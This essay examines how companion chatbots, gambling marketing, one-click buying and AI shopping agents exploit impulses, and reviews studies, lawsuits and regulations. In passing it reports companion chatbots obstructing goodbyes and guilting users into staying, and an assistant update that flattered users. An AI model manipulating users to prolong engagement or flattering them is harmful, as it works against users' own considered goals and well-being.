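Several experiments have found that companions make people less lonely. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), which De Freitas co-wrote, tested this in a single session and over a week in which people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief came largely from feeling heard.

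The review also describes a six-week study in which students assigned a wellness companion ended up with better well-being than students without one. In another study, texting a fellow participant every day reduced loneliness more than texting a companion chatbot. The human pairs had met in person beforehand, though, which may have helped.

The evidence for short-term relief is therefore causal, while most of the evidence for long-term harm is not. Both effects could still be real. Suppose a woman's loneliness is 6 out of 10, and an evening chat with a companion chatbot lowers it to 4 until the next day. If the chats replace some of her calls to friends, her usual level might rise by 0.1 a week. After 20 weeks, a chat would lower her loneliness from 8 to 6. A researcher who measured her before and after any one chat would find the same 2-point drop, but she would now be as lonely after a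 chat as she used to be before one, and she would have more reason to open the app than when she started.

The long-term effect of a companion chatbot depends on what it replaces. If a user would otherwise have watched television alone, there is no reason to expect her usual level of loneliness to rise, so the relief is a benefit with no offsetting harm.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of such replacement among Character.AI users. The researchers surveyed 1,182 people, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the follow-up, people who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others in person had lower well-being. Both correlations were fairly weak. The researchers measured all three things in the same survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends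 first and then turned to a chatbot. Heavier involvement at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. A quarter of the follow-up respondents had stopped using Character.AI.

There is causal evidence that AI can replace human contact, but it comes from people who mostly weren't looking for a companion. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group saw more people in person and became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations. The difference remained among the 442 who answered a survey two weeks later. Their mood and wider well-being did not change significantly.

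Some participants had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to ChatGPT. Only about 3 per cent of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection, so a chatbot can reduce human contact without anyone becoming attached to it. Someone who gave up a companion chatbot would also lose a source of comfort, and might become lonelier.

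### Lawsuits and rules on companions

Several families sued Character.AI after their children came to harm. Those suits settled, so unlike K.G.M.'s case against Meta and YouTube, they produced no verdict on whether the design was to blame.

California's SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Associated Press' *California Governor Signs Laws Aimed at Protecting Kids From Social Media* (2026), the governor signed a law in 2025 requiring platforms to remind users that they are talking to a chatbot. Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026) reports that companies must also have procedures for users at risk of suicide or self-harm, and take further steps if they know a user is a minor.

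In September 2026, California passed stricter rules for minors to replace those further steps. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* describes default limits of one hour at a time and two hours a day. Notifications are off by default, and so is the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions from the age of 16. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must check users' ages or treat everyone as a child.

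China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, also cover adults. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that apps must show a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a pop-up when a user seems dependent. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent, and Hunton's *China’s First Regulatory Framework for Virtual Companions Soon to Take Effect* adds that a special mode for minors must limit their use and spending. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026).

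The Chinese rules also ban designs that make it hard to end a conversation, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada yeni tehlike*, a Turkish newspaper report based on Bloomberg's. Fines usually don't exceed 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), a small sum for a large company, but the authorities can also shut a service down.

The trials, all in adults, offer only indirect evidence on whether such measures work. A limit of one or two hours would not have affected a typical participant in either four-week trial, yet Kirk and colleagues found growing attachment at ten minutes a day or less. Time limits may still help the heaviest users, whom neither trial covered.

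Most people who are reminded that a chatbot isn't human already know it. De Freitas and colleagues' participants knew that Jessie was an AI, and many still said goodbye to it as politely as they would to a person. A reminder to take a break is more likely to work, since the prompt in the app one sec did stop some people from opening other apps. But they saw that prompt before they had started, not two hours into a conversation.

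Switching off a chatbot's memory may reduce attachment less than lawmakers hope. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some of their models access to earlier conversations. Participants noticed, but the access had little effect on how attached they became. The study's four weeks may be too short for a shared history to matter much, and teenagers may respond differently.

The ban on obstructing goodbyes has the most direct support, because people who got a neutral reply in the experiment left within seconds. It will be hardest to enforce against the tactic that worked best, saying "one more thing" as someone is leaving, because friends do that too. A regulator could at least repeat the audit by sending each app a few hundred goodbyes and counting the replies that try to keep the user talking. California will require companies to file annual reports starting in 2027, but those will cover crisis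 referrals and procedures for preventing self-harm, not whether chatbots try to keep users from leaving.

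## Betting offers and one-step purchases

An impulsive bet or late-night purchase can cost someone money within seconds, while a feed or companion chatbot mostly takes up their time. Software can shorten the path from impulse to payment by sending people offers they weren't looking for or by taking over the steps between wanting something and buying it.

The British court case *RTM v Bonne Terre* shows in detail how a betting company used software to target its customers. The claimant, known in court as RTM, described himself as a "recovering online gambling addict", according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025). He bet with Sky Betting and Gaming, which runs Sky Bet, and sued it over its use of his data from 2017 to about the start of 2019. The High Court ruled for him in January 2025, but the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in April 2026.

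### A profile built from a gambler's bets

RTM found out what data the company held on him through formal requests and then the lawsuit. Computer Weekly's *High Court*, a news report on the first ruling, says that Sky Betting kept around 500 continuously updated data points on the behaviour of each customer it tracked. Its marketing team used propensity models, which estimate how likely someone is to do something, such as take up an offer. Customers' responses then fed back into the marketing, in what the High Court called "something of a continuous feedback loop".

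A betting company learns from responses to its offers much as a feed learns from clicks, and those responses are just as ambiguous. The company sees the same response from a customer who would have approved of the bet in advance and from one who had decided that morning not to bet.

Sky Betting had a way to stop marketing to customers at risk, but it never stopped marketing to RTM on those grounds, while its models classified him as a "high-value" customer. The company's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be most at risk. According to the High Court, the company had set the financial triggers so high that a man of RTM's modest means could not have reached them, even when he was spending all the money he could get.

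With a hypothetical trigger of £5,000 in losses a month, a customer who earns £1,500 a month and loses all of it plus £300 of borrowed money would not set it off, while one who earns £20,000 and loses £6,000 would. A trigger based on the share of income lost would flag the first customer, who has lost 120 per cent, before the second, who has lost 30 per cent. To use it, the company would have to know what its customers earn.

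Cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors, seem to have mattered less than news reports on the first ruling suggested. In the Court of Appeal's judgment in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*, Lord Justice Warby (2026) found no evidence that Sky Betting had used cookies for the emails, calls and special offers RTM complained about. The company had built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions, so it would still have had most of the data it needed on a gambler who refused every cookie.

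RTM said the marketing made him gamble and lose more than he otherwise would have. No court has decided whether it did, because the High Court judge ruled on liability first and left remedies for later. The case therefore shows how such a system worked, and how it could favour an impulse, without measuring the harm. The practices also date from 2017 to 2019. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* quotes the company as saying it "fundamentally" disagreed with the ruling and had made significant changes to its controls over the previous six years.

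### What a tick in a box shows

Sky Betting said RTM had agreed to the marketing. Under data protection law, consent has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the company has to prove that it was.

When RTM activated his account in April 2017, he pressed "accept and close" on a banner about cookies. He received no direct marketing until late July, when the company recorded that he had opted in, which he could not remember doing. In 2018, the company asked customers to agree again. They had to scroll through the terms and tick two boxes, then do the same for a privacy notice. The company's records show that RTM ticked all four boxes and chose to keep his existing marketing preferences. He testified that if he had done anything, he would have ticked the boxes to make the material go away.

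The High Court judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, thought the 2018 process was good enough to show that most people who ticked the boxes had made a real choice. But she accepted RTM's evidence that he hadn't, and that his gambling had impaired his decisions about anything to do with it. For him, each box was a step to get past before the next bet. She ruled that he had not consented freely enough, though she said this might be "a fine balance".

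She also accepted that he had wanted the marketing and perhaps even craved it. In effect, she refused to treat a momentary want as a considered goal. A company that relies on a box ticked during a craving infers what a person wants from what he does, like the host who refills the bowl of chips.

The Court of Appeal's official summary of *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026) explains that all three judges rejected this approach because the test of consent is objective. A company has to prove that the customer clearly signalled agreement and that the signal met the four legal criteria, but not what was in the customer's mind.

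Warby reasoned that the law defines consent as an indication of someone's wishes, which is something a person does. A company can design a clear choice, but it can't rule out an addiction it has no way of knowing about, so under the High Court's test no system could be fully lawful. Alcohol sellers would face the same risk, as would any business whose customer was secretly acting under threat. Warby also couldn't tell what the High Court was measuring when it found the "quality" of RTM's consent too low, or where the threshold lay. He added that the law generally holds people to unwise and even irrational decisions if they have the mental capacity to make them.

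The appeal judges also found the first trial unfair to the company, because RTM had never argued that his addiction made his consent invalid and the trial judge had devised that argument herself.

Warby's point about what companies can know is strong for a shop that sells someone a bottle of wine, but weaker for a company with 500 data points on each customer. Sky Betting and the data protection regulator both suggested that consent might be invalid if a company knew, or should have known, that a customer was addicted. Warby rejected this because what the company knows doesn't change whether the customer has agreed. He thought such knowledge might matter to whether the company had used the data fairly, which is a separate legal requirement.

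It can be wrong to send a gambler betting offers even if he has agreed to receive them. RTM's claims of unfairness have yet to be decided, and the case must go back to the High Court. The ruling on consent may not be final. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026), the court gave RTM permission in September 2026 to appeal on part of his case. The questions he raised include whether consent has a subjective element.

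### When a company should have noticed

The Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator, updated its guidance in August 2026 to follow the Court of Appeal. Mondaq's *UK Data Protection Consent* explains that consent can now be valid even if the company knows the customer is vulnerable. But the company may still be unable to rely on that consent, because using the data could be unfair if the company knows, or reasonably ought to know, about the vulnerability.

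Gamblers' negligence claims have also raised the question of what a company should have known. Lee Gibson, a wealthy property owner, placed more than 30,000 bets with Betfair over ten years and lost nearly £1.5 million. ReadWrite's *Court rejects punter's Betfair gambling losses appeal* (2025) reports that he lost his case because the courts concluded that Betfair neither knew nor ought to have known that he was a problem gambler. His large rental income may have made him look able to afford the losses, whereas RTM was too poor to reach the triggers.

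In November 2026, the High Court dismissed a claim against Betfair's operator by the family of Luke Ashton, a customer who had taken his own life. The court refused to turn the gambling regulator's code of practice into a duty of care that customers could sue over (Tupikova, 2026, *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair*). A legal expert said the ruling narrows the circumstances in which a company counts as having known about a customer's disorder (Evans, 2026, *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators*).

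If a company is liable only for what it knew, it has little reason to look for problem gamblers, though it has good reason to look for people who respond to offers. The words "ought to know" are meant to prevent this. They would work better if courts asked what a company could have learned from the data it already used for marketing. A model that can predict who will take up a free bet could probably also help identify people who keep raising their stakes after a loss.

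### Convenience or impulse

Betting offers reach people who weren't about to bet, while one-click buying affects people already looking at a product. The shop stores their address and card details, so one click places the order.

One-click buying could raise sales for two different reasons. Suppose shoppers would pay 3 to avoid filling in a checkout form. One shopper needs printer paper that costs 10 and is worth 12 to her. With the form, buying it would leave her 1 worse off, so she doesn't bother. With one click, she buys it and is 2 better off. Late at night, another shopper sees a jacket that also costs 10. It seems worth 12 to him then, but by morning it will seem worth 6. The form would have stopped him too, but with one click he buys the jacket and is 4 worse off by his own later judgement. The shop sells one more item in each case, but only the jacket buyer follows an impulse at the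 expense of a considered goal.

A rise in spending, however large or long-lasting, therefore can't settle the question. Returns are better evidence, but many people keep things they regret buying because sending them back is a chore. A shop could ask buyers a week later whether they would place the same order again. It could also ask people in the morning whether they want one-click buying switched on that evening, the test Allcott, Gentzkow and Song propose for addictive features. The buyer of the printer paper would leave it on, but the buyer of the jacket might switch it off if he knew his own habits.

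Present bias is another reason to treat bets and online purchases differently. A bet is exciting at once and the regret comes later, whereas a jacket ordered online takes days to arrive. If the buyer pays by credit card, the bill comes later too, so the buyer is in much the same position as a viewer who has to order a video well ahead. Present bias is therefore a problem in online shopping mainly when people enjoy the buying itself or the shop delivers within the hour.

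### AI agents that place the order

An AI agent can handle more of a purchase than a one-click button can. In 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let ChatGPT users ask for a product, choose one from the suggestions and buy it without leaving the chat. Amazon's Buy for Me, launched the same year, placed orders on other companies' websites. In both, the user still had to confirm the details before the purchase went through.

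A result about one-click buying wouldn't apply to AI shopping agents, because they change the search as well as the payment. Someone comparing headphones may lose interest after ten minutes, and an agent that finds a pair in seconds removes that chance to reconsider. But it can also check 30 shops, find the same pair for £20 less, or point out that the buyer already owns something similar. Studies of people using agents are needed to show whether they spend more or less, and whether they regret it.

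Whether a one-step purchase serves an impulse or a plan depends largely on when the user gives the instruction. Someone who types "Buy those boots now" at midnight is acting on a momentary want, while someone who types "Buy those boots if they fall below £80 this month" on a Sunday morning is making a plan. In the second case, the agent also saves the user from visiting the shop every few days and seeing everything else on sale. Asking for confirmation at the time of purchase protects against mistakes in both cases, but it does little against the midnight impulse, because the user has only just asked for the boots and still wants them.

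A pause before buying would do more. An agent could hold any order placed after ten in the evening until the next morning and then ask again. It could also enforce a monthly budget, with changes taking effect only the following day, like the limits in Phone Dashboard. An overnight hold would sometimes lose a buyer the last concert ticket, so people would want exceptions, and late at night they could argue that an impulse purchase qualifies as one. A company that earns a commission on each sale has less reason to offer a hold than one that charges a subscription.

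An agent that learned from its user's past orders could make the same mistake as the pantry that reorders Doritos. If a person often buys clothes late at night, the agent might suggest more clothes at that hour.

### Time to change one's mind

The law mostly holds people to their agreements, even unwise ones, so consumers who change their minds need a specific rule that lets them back out. In Britain and the European Union, people can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The rule has exceptions, such as goods made to order, but it gives people time to reconsider an impulse purchase. It should also apply to orders placed by an AI agent, because the right comes from the sale, regardless of who filled in the form.

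A right to cancel helps buyers less than it could because people tend to put off returns. An agent could help by filling in the return form and booking the collection. Buyers would then get more use out of the right, and shops that count on people not getting round to returns would lose money.

Gambling is excluded from this right because customers would cancel their losing bets, so protection has to come before the bet. Licensed gambling sites in Britain must let customers set financial limits. Lower limits apply straight away, but a customer who asks for a higher limit has to wait 24 hours. The delay guards against impulsive increases while still letting customers raise their limits after a day's thought.

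A limit on one betting account would also apply to an agent using that account, but it wouldn't stop the customer or the agent from opening another account elsewhere. A budget built into the agent could cover every shop and betting site the agent deals with, but the user could get round it by placing the bet by hand.

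## Assistants designed for long-term goals

An AI agent can easily follow a monthly budget because the user has put the goal into numbers. Most long-term goals, such as getting on better with a sister or finding the right job, are vaguer. An assistant that serves these goals has to judge when to do as the user asks and when to object.

Anderson and colleagues propose that every provider offer at least one mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Users would have to switch it on. The default mode could stay as it is for coding, summaries and other tasks where users can judge the answer immediately.

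### One request, three roles

In the proposed mode, users choose the assistant's role. A concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks things through with the user, and a coach challenges the user when it matters. Anderson and colleagues argue that today's assistants act as concierges unless a safety rule makes them refuse.

Suppose a nurse comes home from a terrible shift and types, "Write my resignation letter." A month ago, she told the assistant that she wanted to finish a specialist course, which her hospital is paying for. The course has four months left. As a concierge, the assistant writes the letter. As a collaborator, it asks what happened and works out with her what leaving now would mean, including whether she would have to repay the fees. As a coach, it advises her to wait, because she said the course mattered to her and she is deciding an hour after a bad shift, but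 it writes the letter if she still wants it.

Anderson and colleagues argue that the assistant must give a reason when it objects and must let the user overrule it. If the nurse has been planning for weeks to leave but never mentioned it, she can see from the reason what the assistant has misunderstood.

The proposed assistant would also watch for patterns across conversations, such as lost sleep, repeated requests for reassurance or reliance on it for ordinary decisions. It would first slow down, point out the pattern and ask whether the user wants it to play a different role. It would suggest outside help only after that.

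### Training on results that arrive late

To train a good coach, a company has to find out how the coach's advice turned out. The nurse may not know for four months. By then she may have exchanged 300 messages with the assistant, talked to friends and got a new manager. Even if she reports no regrets, the company can't easily tell which replies helped. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem. Longer delays make feedback rarer and noisier. Anderson and colleagues argue that training then drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful, such as approval or continued use.

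Suppose one change to a chatbot raises the share of answers that users approve of from 50 to 60 per cent, and another raises the share of users who don't regret a decision from 50 to 51 per cent. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the first effect, a company needs about 400 ratings per version. For the second, it needs about 39,000 follow-up answers per version. If one user in 20 replies, the company must contact nearly 800,000 people per version. A very large company could do this to check a new model, but not to score every reply. Anderson and colleagues therefore suggest using follow-ups to evaluate models first, and to train them only where the answers prove reliable.

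They illustrate the training problem with someone who keeps asking what a romantic interest's ambiguous behaviour means. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer on any one day, and most raters would like it. If the assistant repeats it for weeks, the person may put off looking honestly at the situation.

The cheapest remedy for a company is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user to tolerate uncertainty or to consider the other person's point of view. Someone still has to show that these features lead to better outcomes. Otherwise the company has only replaced one proxy with another, and its chatbot may encourage users to consider the other person's point of view even when that doesn't help them.

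A more demanding method trains a second model to predict, partway through a conversation, how things will turn out. Training then rewards each reply by the change in that prediction, on top of the reward for the eventual outcome. If the predicted chance of a good outcome starts at 50 per cent, falls to 45 after a comforting reply and rises to 60 after an honest question, the two replies receive −0.05 and +0.15. These extra rewards always add up to the difference between the last prediction and the first, here +0.10, so a chatbot can't increase their total just by prolonging the conversation. The method gives feedback on every reply, but people still have to decide what a good outcome is.

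The most expensive method is to follow up with users and train the model toward whole conversations that left them with less regret or a clearer view of their situation.

Anderson and colleagues suggest that studies use established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and measures specific to the decision. The specific measures seem more promising, since the British trial of personal advice from GPT-4o found no lasting effect on general well-being. Anderson and colleagues also want companies to rerun the same test conversations after every major update, and to check whether some groups of users get more flattery or more criticism than others.

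Critics might object that such follow-ups are too noisy and would invite surveillance. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult, but reply that it should be voluntary and collect as little data as possible. They add that companies already train on engagement, which can also affect people's lives in the long run, and that nobody audits this training.

Another objection is that a company could get the same result with better instructions and menus, without retraining the model. Anderson and colleagues expect a model's training for approval to keep working against those changes. They may be right, but models in *LLMs as Oracles* did give fewer verdicts when told that the user wanted to work things out alone. Changing the instructions takes little work, so a company could start there and see how much was left to fix.

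### What a person would choose on full consideration

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, set a slightly different target. They borrow the term *reflective equilibrium* from the philosopher John Rawls and use it for the choice a person would make after carefully considering all the information available at the time. If *D* is what someone actually chooses and *D*\* is what they would choose in reflective equilibrium, their error is

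ε = *D* − *D*\*

People who rely on revealed preference assume this error is roughly zero, while those who design nudges, such as enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out, assume nearly everyone errs in the same direction.

Suppose two employees each put 4 per cent of their pay into a pension. On reflection, one would choose 8 per cent, while the other has expensive credit card debt and would choose 2. A default of 8 per cent corrects the first employee's mistake but triples the second's, from 2 percentage points too much to 6. Ludwig and colleagues want algorithms to act as "thought partners" that help each person work out which way to adjust.

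One proposed model for such assistants is Save More Tomorrow, a savings programme with a human adviser. Of 315 employees offered a conversation with the adviser, 286 accepted. Of those, 28 per cent raised their savings immediately, 56 per cent arranged to save more from their next pay rise, and 16 per cent made no change. Committing a future pay rise suits people with present bias because they give up nothing today. Software would also have to learn the adviser's discretion. His planning program usually recommended the maximum the rules allowed, which made the average worker "shut down" and do nothing, so he capped the recommended increase at 5 per cent unless people said they could manage more.

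Anderson and colleagues propose judging advice by regret, but this can penalise good advice that was followed by bad luck. If the nurse stays and the hospital cancels her course a month later, she may regret staying even though it was a sensible decision. Ludwig and colleagues would judge the decision by what she could have known. That is fairer to the adviser but harder to measure, because nobody observes what she would have chosen if she had considered it fully.

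They suggest testing whether a decision is stable. A company could give a small random sample of users different suggestions, frame the choice in different ways, and see whether they change their minds. Ludwig and colleagues call this test imperfect. A stubborn person would pass it, and a gambler might pass it during a craving, while someone torn between two equally good jobs would fail.

Ludwig and colleagues offer little evidence that chatbots can serve people's long-term goals. They had a language model rewrite a confusing court summons and the terms of two credit cards, and the results are easier to read. When other researchers redesigned the summons by hand, about 15 per cent fewer people missed their court dates, but Ludwig and colleagues didn't test whether the chatbot's version would help too. They also report that GPT-4o correctly advised against spending more on a doomed project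 just because so much money had already gone into it, but they leave open whether students given such advice would still make that mistake.

Their best experimental evidence is a randomised trial of training for 2,070 Chicago police officers. The course, which included practice in a computer simulator, reduced both non-lethal use of force and discretionary arrests for minor offences by 23 per cent. The trial shows that training can change consequential decisions, but it doesn't isolate the simulator's contribution or show that officers came closer to what they would choose on reflection.

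### Two trials of goal-setting chatbots

Chatbots have been tested more directly on the narrower task of helping people set goals. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 543 people in Britain to one of five chatbots, each of which asked them to set a personal goal and plan how to act on it. Goals ranged from learning a programming language to running a marathon. The trial took place in December 2024, and the chatbots that used a language model ran on GPT-4o.

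The control chatbot explained what makes a good goal and a good plan, then let people type in their own. A scripted version guided them step by step. The other three added to the script examples tailored to the user, feedback that prompted users for missing details before moving on, or both. Two coders rated how specific each goal was and how well each plan tied an action to a time, place or other cue. Participants rated how strongly they intended to act.

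| Chatbot | Specific goal (0–4) | Quality of plan (0–4) | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.15 | 0.85 | 5.87 |
| Guidance | 2.74 | 2.11 | 5.56 |
| Guidance and examples | 2.63 | 1.79 | 5.52 |
| Guidance and feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 5.36 |
| All three | 3.62 | 3.24 | 5.22 |

Feedback clearly improved what people wrote, but scores were higher partly because people answered the chatbot's questions. The coders gave points for a time frame and a measurable result, and the chatbot with feedback kept asking until people supplied both. The tailored examples did no better than the script alone.

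People who used the chatbot with all three features had weaker intentions to act than the control group, a statistically significant difference. They may have felt that the goal was no longer their own. Or the details may have made them notice how much work it would take, in which case their weaker intentions may be more realistic. The trial can't show which explanation is right, because Schimpf and colleagues didn't check whether anyone later reached their goal.

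*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026), a second trial by an overlapping team, did follow up with participants. The researchers asked 517 working adults in Britain and the United States to set three goals for the coming month. Roughly a third talked for about 22 minutes with Leon, an AI career coach built on Claude Sonnet. Others answered written questions on similar topics, and the control group only typed in their goals.

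Two weeks later, the 323 people in the final analysis rated their progress on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.45 with Leon, 3.34 with the written questions and 3.02 with no help. The average Leon user reported more progress than about 63 per cent of those who had no help. The small difference between Leon and the written questions could easily be due to chance.

The comparison with the questionnaire is also uneven. People had to spend at least 20 minutes on it, and 53 gave up, so those who finished may have been unusually determined. All the progress is self-reported, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed.

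Leon's users felt more accountable for their goals than people in either of the other groups. People who felt more accountable also reported more progress, and this is mainly how Schimpf and colleagues explain any advantage Leon had over the questionnaire. Leon's users did not, on average, choose goals that they valued more for their own sake. The coach may therefore be better at making people feel that someone expects results from them than at helping them discover what they want. That feeling depends on people's readiness to treat software as a person, which companion chatbots also use when they make users feel guilty about leaving.

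However, about 40 per cent of the goals people set with Leon had nothing to do with their careers, compared with 11 to 13 per cent in the other groups. Leon's instructions were to help with career goals but to follow users' own priorities if they resisted. People filling in a form that asks for three career goals mostly list three career goals, even if they would rather spend more time with their children.

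### What developers promise

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want their assistants to serve people's long-term interests. Anthropic says this in a long document about the character it wants its model Claude to have. According to Fortune (2026), the company published the document in January 2026 and uses it in training, where the model criticises and revises its own answers using the document's principles.

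Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to avoid flattery. People should come back to Claude for the same reason they go back to a good friend, because it does them good, and not out of compulsion. The document accepts users' reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document and promises to be open about the differences.

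OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published a few months after the company withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, says that OpenAI's goal "isn't to hold your attention" and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and said that ChatGPT shouldn't answer a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should help the user think it through.

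In the same post, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. People may also return out of habit, as they do with feeds.

Outside researchers don't appear to have tested these promises directly. *LLMs as Oracles* provides the closest evidence. It found that GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, gave verdicts on personal questions more readily than any other model family tested. OpenAI's promise concerned only high-stakes decisions, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI broke it. A simple direct test would be to ask ChatGPT a few hundred versions of the break-up question after each update and count how often it tells the user what to do.

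### How assistants earn money

A flat subscription gives a company mixed incentives. Each extra message adds to its computing costs, so its most profitable customers are those who pay every month but rarely send messages. Those customers, however, may cancel. A company that charges by usage earns more from every additional request, whether or not it helps anyone.

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported in August that advertising in ChatGPT was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, less than 200 days after launch. That is still less than a dollar a year for each of the more than one billion weekly users. By late October, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*, adverts had reached 89 countries, though only on the free plan and a plan called Go.

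OpenAI says that adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* explains that one system writes the answer while another reads the conversation and looks for an advert to show below it. This is OpenAI's own account, which nobody outside the company has verified.

Even if the separation is complete, companies still have an incentive to keep people talking, since a longer conversation has room for more adverts. That incentive may be weaker than it is for a video feed, because advertisers probably pay most to reach people who are about to buy something, and those people don't need to stay for hours. But an advert that appears just as someone mentions wanting new boots can turn a passing wish into a purchase.

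AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* reports that OpenAI's advertising principles put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. It also describes Anthropic's television adverts mocking the idea of a chatbot slipping sales pitches into its advice. Daily downloads of Claude rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February. A reputation for being on the user's side can evidently be worth money, so companies have a reason to make such promises and some reason to keep them.

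That reason is weakest when serving users means losing their business. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* says that as the company's systems move "from novelty to habit", people use them more deeply and persistently, which strengthens its finances. Many habits are good, but a company that depends on habitual use has little to gain from an assistant that advises people to ask a friend instead.

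### Who decides what is good for the user

A coach that objects to a user's resignation letter may seem paternalistic. Anderson and colleagues address this by letting users choose the assistant's role, see the reasons for its advice and overrule it. They admit that this doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a company still steers people through its defaults and labels. For example, some people will pick "coach" over "concierge" because it sounds more admirable.

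The company also decides what to reward. If it trains the coach to help people tolerate uncertainty, it has taken a position on how to live, and some people are better off deciding quickly. Anderson and colleagues also want the mode to consider harm to other people and society's shared understanding of facts. A company that pursues these worthy aims should say so, because they are not the user's long-term goals.

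Relying on goals that users have stated themselves is safer, but people change their minds. The assistant can't tell from one message whether the nurse's letter is an impulse or a considered decision that replaces her old goal. If it always defers to the latest request, it acts as a concierge again, but holding her to what she said a month ago may keep her in a job she has good reason to leave.

Time helps to separate the two cases. The assistant could write the letter at once and offer to ask her about it the next morning. If she still wants to send it then, the assistant should treat leaving as her new goal and stop arguing. People who know that they give in easily could choose a stricter version in advance, in which changes take effect the next day, as in Phone Dashboard. The stricter version would still need exceptions, since someone who needs to get away from an abusive manager shouldn't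 be delayed by her own software.

An optional mode will also miss many of the people who need it. Like phone time limits, it would appeal mainly to people who already know they have a problem. People whose delusions a chatbot is reinforcing are even less likely to look for a coach.

Making the coach the default would reach people who wouldn't turn it on, but it would also impose coaching on everyone who just wants help with a letter. Some protections could apply to everyone without this problem. A chatbot can avoid flattery and let people leave when they say goodbye without assessing their goals. For the coach's other features, how a company offers the mode may matter as much as what the mode does. Ninety-one per cent of the employees in Save More Tomorrow accepted advice when someone approached them, so asking users directly after a few weeks might attract far more people than a setting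 in a menu.

To test whether such a coach helps, a company should offer it to a randomly chosen half of its users and compare everyone who got the offer, including those who declined, with everyone who didn't. Comparing only people who chose the coach with people who didn't would credit the coach with results that came from the first group's greater determination.
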